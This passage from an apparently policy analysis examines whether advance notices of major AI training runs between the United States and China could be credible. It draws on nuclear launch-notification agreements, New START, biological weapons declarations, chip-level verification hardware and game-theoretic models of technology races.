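The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) then extended the practice by requiring each country to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. In December 2000 Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum that extended notice to space rocket launches and added reports after each launch, according to documents collected by the Acronym Institute.

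Both countries needed these notices to interpret what their early-warning satellites saw. The satellites would detect a rocket's exhaust almost at once, with or without a notice. The Russian commentator Korotchenko told TASS that advance notice let warning crews track a test and made them less likely to mistake it for an attack. The sender badly wants the other side to believe an honest notice, and a false one would be obvious within minutes. Launch notices are therefore useful even though they are cheap talk, and the satellites provide an automatic check on them.

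A training run has no such check. The launch record is a better guide to notices about things a rival can see anyway, such as the opening of a large data center, than to notices about what the chips inside are doing.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, combined notices with checks. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Every missile carried its own identifier, and each country watched the other with its own satellites. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, notifications and test measurements, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russian officials said they would still respect the treaty's main limits, according to the Congressional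 Research Service (2026). After the suspension, the United States had to judge that promise mainly from its own intelligence. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The interruption was easy to notice, but it was a poor warning of a nuclear buildup. Russia tied its decision to Western support for Ukraine and to British and French nuclear weapons, so the notices stopped because of a quarrel over other matters. A government that stopped announcing training runs might likewise be hiding one, or it might be angry about chip exports. Moscow said in 2023 that it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Those notices probably survived because theirs was the only exchange whose failure could have led to a nuclear war by mistake.

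The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, asks many more countries to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. More than 140 states have subscribed, though China had not by 2025. A country can subscribe without sending notices. In 2010 Arab News reported that Russia had sent notices for years and then stopped in about 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. The United States then promised to announce its commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, and a diplomat expected Russia to resume. Reciprocity evidently mattered more than the text of the code. Lamberth and Scharre report a similar pattern in wartime, citing a study of 48 wars between states in which the political scientist James Morrow found that a violation by one side nearly always led the other to respond in kind.

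In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile and space launches, including the class of missile, the time, the launch area and the direction of flight. Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026), a report from Russian state media, lists neither Russia nor China among the signatories. Russia's foreign ministry replied that it did not consider the appeal addressed to Russia, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

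Шульга reports in *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски* that Russia has also tested weapons without any notice. Analysts counted at least 13 tests of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, between 2017 and 2019. The 1988 agreement covers only ballistic missiles, so it did not require Russia to announce these tests. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it covered only training runs and a developer made its next big advance by some other method.

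### Biological declarations and the wider record

The Biological Weapons Convention's reporting system is much closer to an unchecked notice of training runs. Since 1987 its members have been expected to submit a yearly declaration. The declarations at first covered subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, and in 1991 the members added vaccine plants and past weapons programs. In most years fewer than half of the members submitted one. No inspectorate checks the declarations, so nobody can say what share of them is accurate.

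At least one declaration was badly misleading. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange while it ran its secret weapons program, which Russia admitted only in 1992. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Soviet scientists worked in closed cities that most maps did not show. A form listing legitimate laboratories did not reveal this work, and a list of declared training runs would be no more help in finding an undeclared one.

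In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements into four levels of oversight. The agreements date from 1817 to 2021 and come from a database at Uppsala University. At the top level, an independent body checks what states say. An unverified notice belongs at the second level, where states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements are at the bottom level, which has no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

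These figures show that governments often sign agreements that include no checks. They can't show whether such agreements fail more often, because Wan and colleagues counted the texts' requirements and did not measure compliance.

A second study from the same project, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. Ten clauses prohibit interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation, and seven prohibit concealment. All 17 are in treaties between two parties. The United States and China could improve an agreement on notice by adding such clauses, without admitting inspectors. If a promise not to disguise power plants and cooling equipment raised the chance of catching a secret run from 60 to 80 percent, a search that found nothing would reduce the estimate in the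 opening example to 8 percent instead of 15.

### What a government gives away

Governments could make their notices more believable by allowing more checks, but those checks may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, argue that this risk is a major reason why arms control is rare.

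According to Daley, the problem is worst when a state can't learn enough from outside and has to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. He cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of a missile silo, which is large, fixed and has one purpose, with a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons. A data center is large like a silo but has many possible uses, like a fermenter. Inspectors who entered one to measure a training run could also learn how fast the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military or intelligence work.

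A simple notice reveals much less than that, but a rival can still learn from it when to expect a new model and when theft or sabotage would be most rewarding. Governments could limit the damage by leaving out the location, naming a month instead of a day, or giving the size as a range. But a vaguer notice is less useful because it is harder to disprove. Hardly any evidence could contradict an announcement of "a run between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP this spring".

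Daley thinks better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because the AI tools that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from innocent-looking data. A series of routine reports, combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them again later with better tools. A cautious government therefore supplies less, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more, and the request confirms the first government's fear of spying.

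The test-ban talks of 1963 show how a dispute over verification can end. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They could not agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks. Daley argues that the numbers three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific results, and opponents of an agreement can always demand less doubt.

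Daley's argument applies more strongly to inspections and chip records than to notices. A rival will analyze power use and satellite images whether or not it receives a notice. Daley concedes this when he says that cooperative safeguards cannot bind national intelligence agencies. A government that sends four short notices a year adds only a little to what its rival can already infer. But such notices also add little assurance, so governments that want more assurance will face the problem Daley describes.

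### Checks that reveal very little

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Any channel that carries evidence should separate the answer about compliance from other information, and the inspected country should be able to see exactly what the other side collected and kept. A verifier might ask, "Did these chips carry out any undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP?" and receive only a yes or a no.

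Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if a rival asks often enough. By varying the threshold, the rival could halve the range of possible sizes with each question, so ten questions would narrow it by a factor of about a thousand. The two governments would therefore have to fix the questions in advance. Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure has shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six narrow tasks. Nobody has shown that these methods would work across a whole agreement, against a state trying to learn more.

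The chips used for a training run could provide evidence that a notice is accurate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added security processor that can prove claims about how the chip has been used. A rival would have to trust that processor, and they suggest several ways to earn that trust. The two sides could design it together and justify every choice. Or each side could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock itself if the two processors gave different outputs. They expect the extra hardware to be affordable. For example, overhead might rise from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

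Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat adds *n* altered chips to production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is 63 percent for 1,000 chips and more than 99.9 percent for 10,000, roughly the number of H100s needed to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Sampling is much less effective against a thief, who might need to compromise only one device to steal a finished model.

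If such hardware caught 90 percent of the secret runs that the original search missed, the estimate in the opening example would fall below 2 percent. That figure is optimistic because the hardware would first have to be in use, and millions of existing AI chips lack it. A government could also hide a run on unregistered chips, where no security processor would report it. Aarne and Petrie would deal with this through registers of factories and data centers, supported by national intelligence agencies, so the hardware would supplement the search but could not replace it.

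### Whether knowing more makes a race more dangerous

This report has so far assumed that an accurate notice is good for both sides if they are able to give it. Some mathematical models of technology races give reason to doubt this. The earliest, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Another number, *e*, measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

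If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader far in front can afford to be careful, while one that is barely ahead abandons nearly all precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team stays fairly safe because it expects to win anyway. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

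| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

AI developers know roughly how capable their own models are, so a notice would move them from the fourth column toward the fifth. Between bitter enemies, this move raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, but it reduces the risk in the last row, where enmity is lower.

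In the model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a number they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, a team that is slightly behind still has a good chance of winning. In their main example, sharing information increases the risk only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 in the score gives the leader a 65 percent chance of winning. If a small lead helps less than that, sharing information reduces the risk, because rivals who find they are far apart compete less and those who are close gain little from cutting corners.

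Openness about a state's abilities has set off a race in some cases but not in others. The Soviet Union showed its abilities publicly by launching the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had progressed. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast these cases with the treaty on nuclear nonproliferation, under which most states accept openness and do not try to catch up with powers that are visibly far ahead.

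A notice of planned FLOP would be less precise than the information in these models, since computation is only a rough guide to capability. The models also let each side choose its safety level only once. A real government could see its rival slow down and slow down in response, but representing this requires a model in which each side can act more than once over time.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, provide one. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed, and both risk disaster if either gets ahead of it. Each firm sees the other's internal models only after a delay. Whether they can keep to a safe pace depends on how dangerous racing is:

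- If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they cannot keep to a safe pace, however short the delay.
- If it is in the middle range, they can do so only if the delay is shorter than a critical value.
- If it is at least (1 − *g*)α, they can do so with any delay.

Here *g* is the speed of safety research compared with the fastest possible development, α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. If α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, the discount rate is 3, and the danger is constant once development gets ahead of safety, the middle range of danger runs from 0.5 to 1. The longest delay the firms can tolerate is 0.04 units of time when the danger is 0.55, and 0.87 units, about twenty times as long, when it is 0.95. The more both firms fear a disaster, the longer they can tolerate not knowing what the other is doing. Racing remains possible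 in every case, so seeing each other sooner makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model by the same economists, in which a firm that stops developing can never restart and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If they trust each other moderately, somewhat faster news can destroy an agreement to stop early, because each firm now prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first, but still faster news restores the agreement.

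The case for transparency in these two models is stronger than the case against it in the first two, because AI rivals watch each other continually and can change course. But in both models, whatever a firm eventually sees is true. A notice shortens the delay only if the recipient believes it, so the results support observation and verification more than unchecked announcements.

### When a leader or a laggard would want to give notice

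A government in the lead has the most to lose from announcing its plans, especially if even a brief lead may prove permanent, as Daley warns. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds that certainty is dangerous, because a front-runner that knows exactly what it takes to reach superintelligence may be tempted to race for it, while one that is unsure can't count on winning.

A leader has better reasons to give notice when it fears its rival's reaction more than its rival's progress. If Beijing might respond to a surprise by rushing out an unsafe model or attacking a data center, Washington could gain from giving notice. A very large lead may also be worth displaying. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states sometimes reveal their strength to discourage competitors, and a laggard that knows it can't win has less reason to cut corners. Notice is harder to justify when the lead is only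 a few months, because sixty days' warning would give away much of the advantage and the rival might use the time to speed up its own work.

A laggard would nearly always like to receive notices. It will be less keen to send them if secrecy is its main advantage, as Japan believed in the 1930s, or if it has almost caught up and an announcement would spur the leader on. It might agree to send them if it wanted to correct an exaggerated estimate of its strength, though its word alone would not be enough. The leader could also offer something in exchange for the information. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a related bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A notice requires the laggard to give up much less, so the leader might not have to offer as much.

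In 2026 the United States and China met some of these conditions. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that a channel for AI incidents requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Notices of planned runs require more, because they also reveal competitive plans. In the same article George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, said that Beijing saw American hopes of widening the gap as the main problem. A government that believes its rival wants to pull further ahead will treat each notice as a measure of how far behind it is.

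Two terms could make a first exchange less risky for both governments. If they sent their notices on the same day, neither could see the other's plans before sending its own. If either could stop as soon as the other did, the leader would not have to keep supplying information without receiving any. But those terms would not give a laggard a reason to announce a run that it expected to put it ahead, which is the run the leader would most want to hear about.
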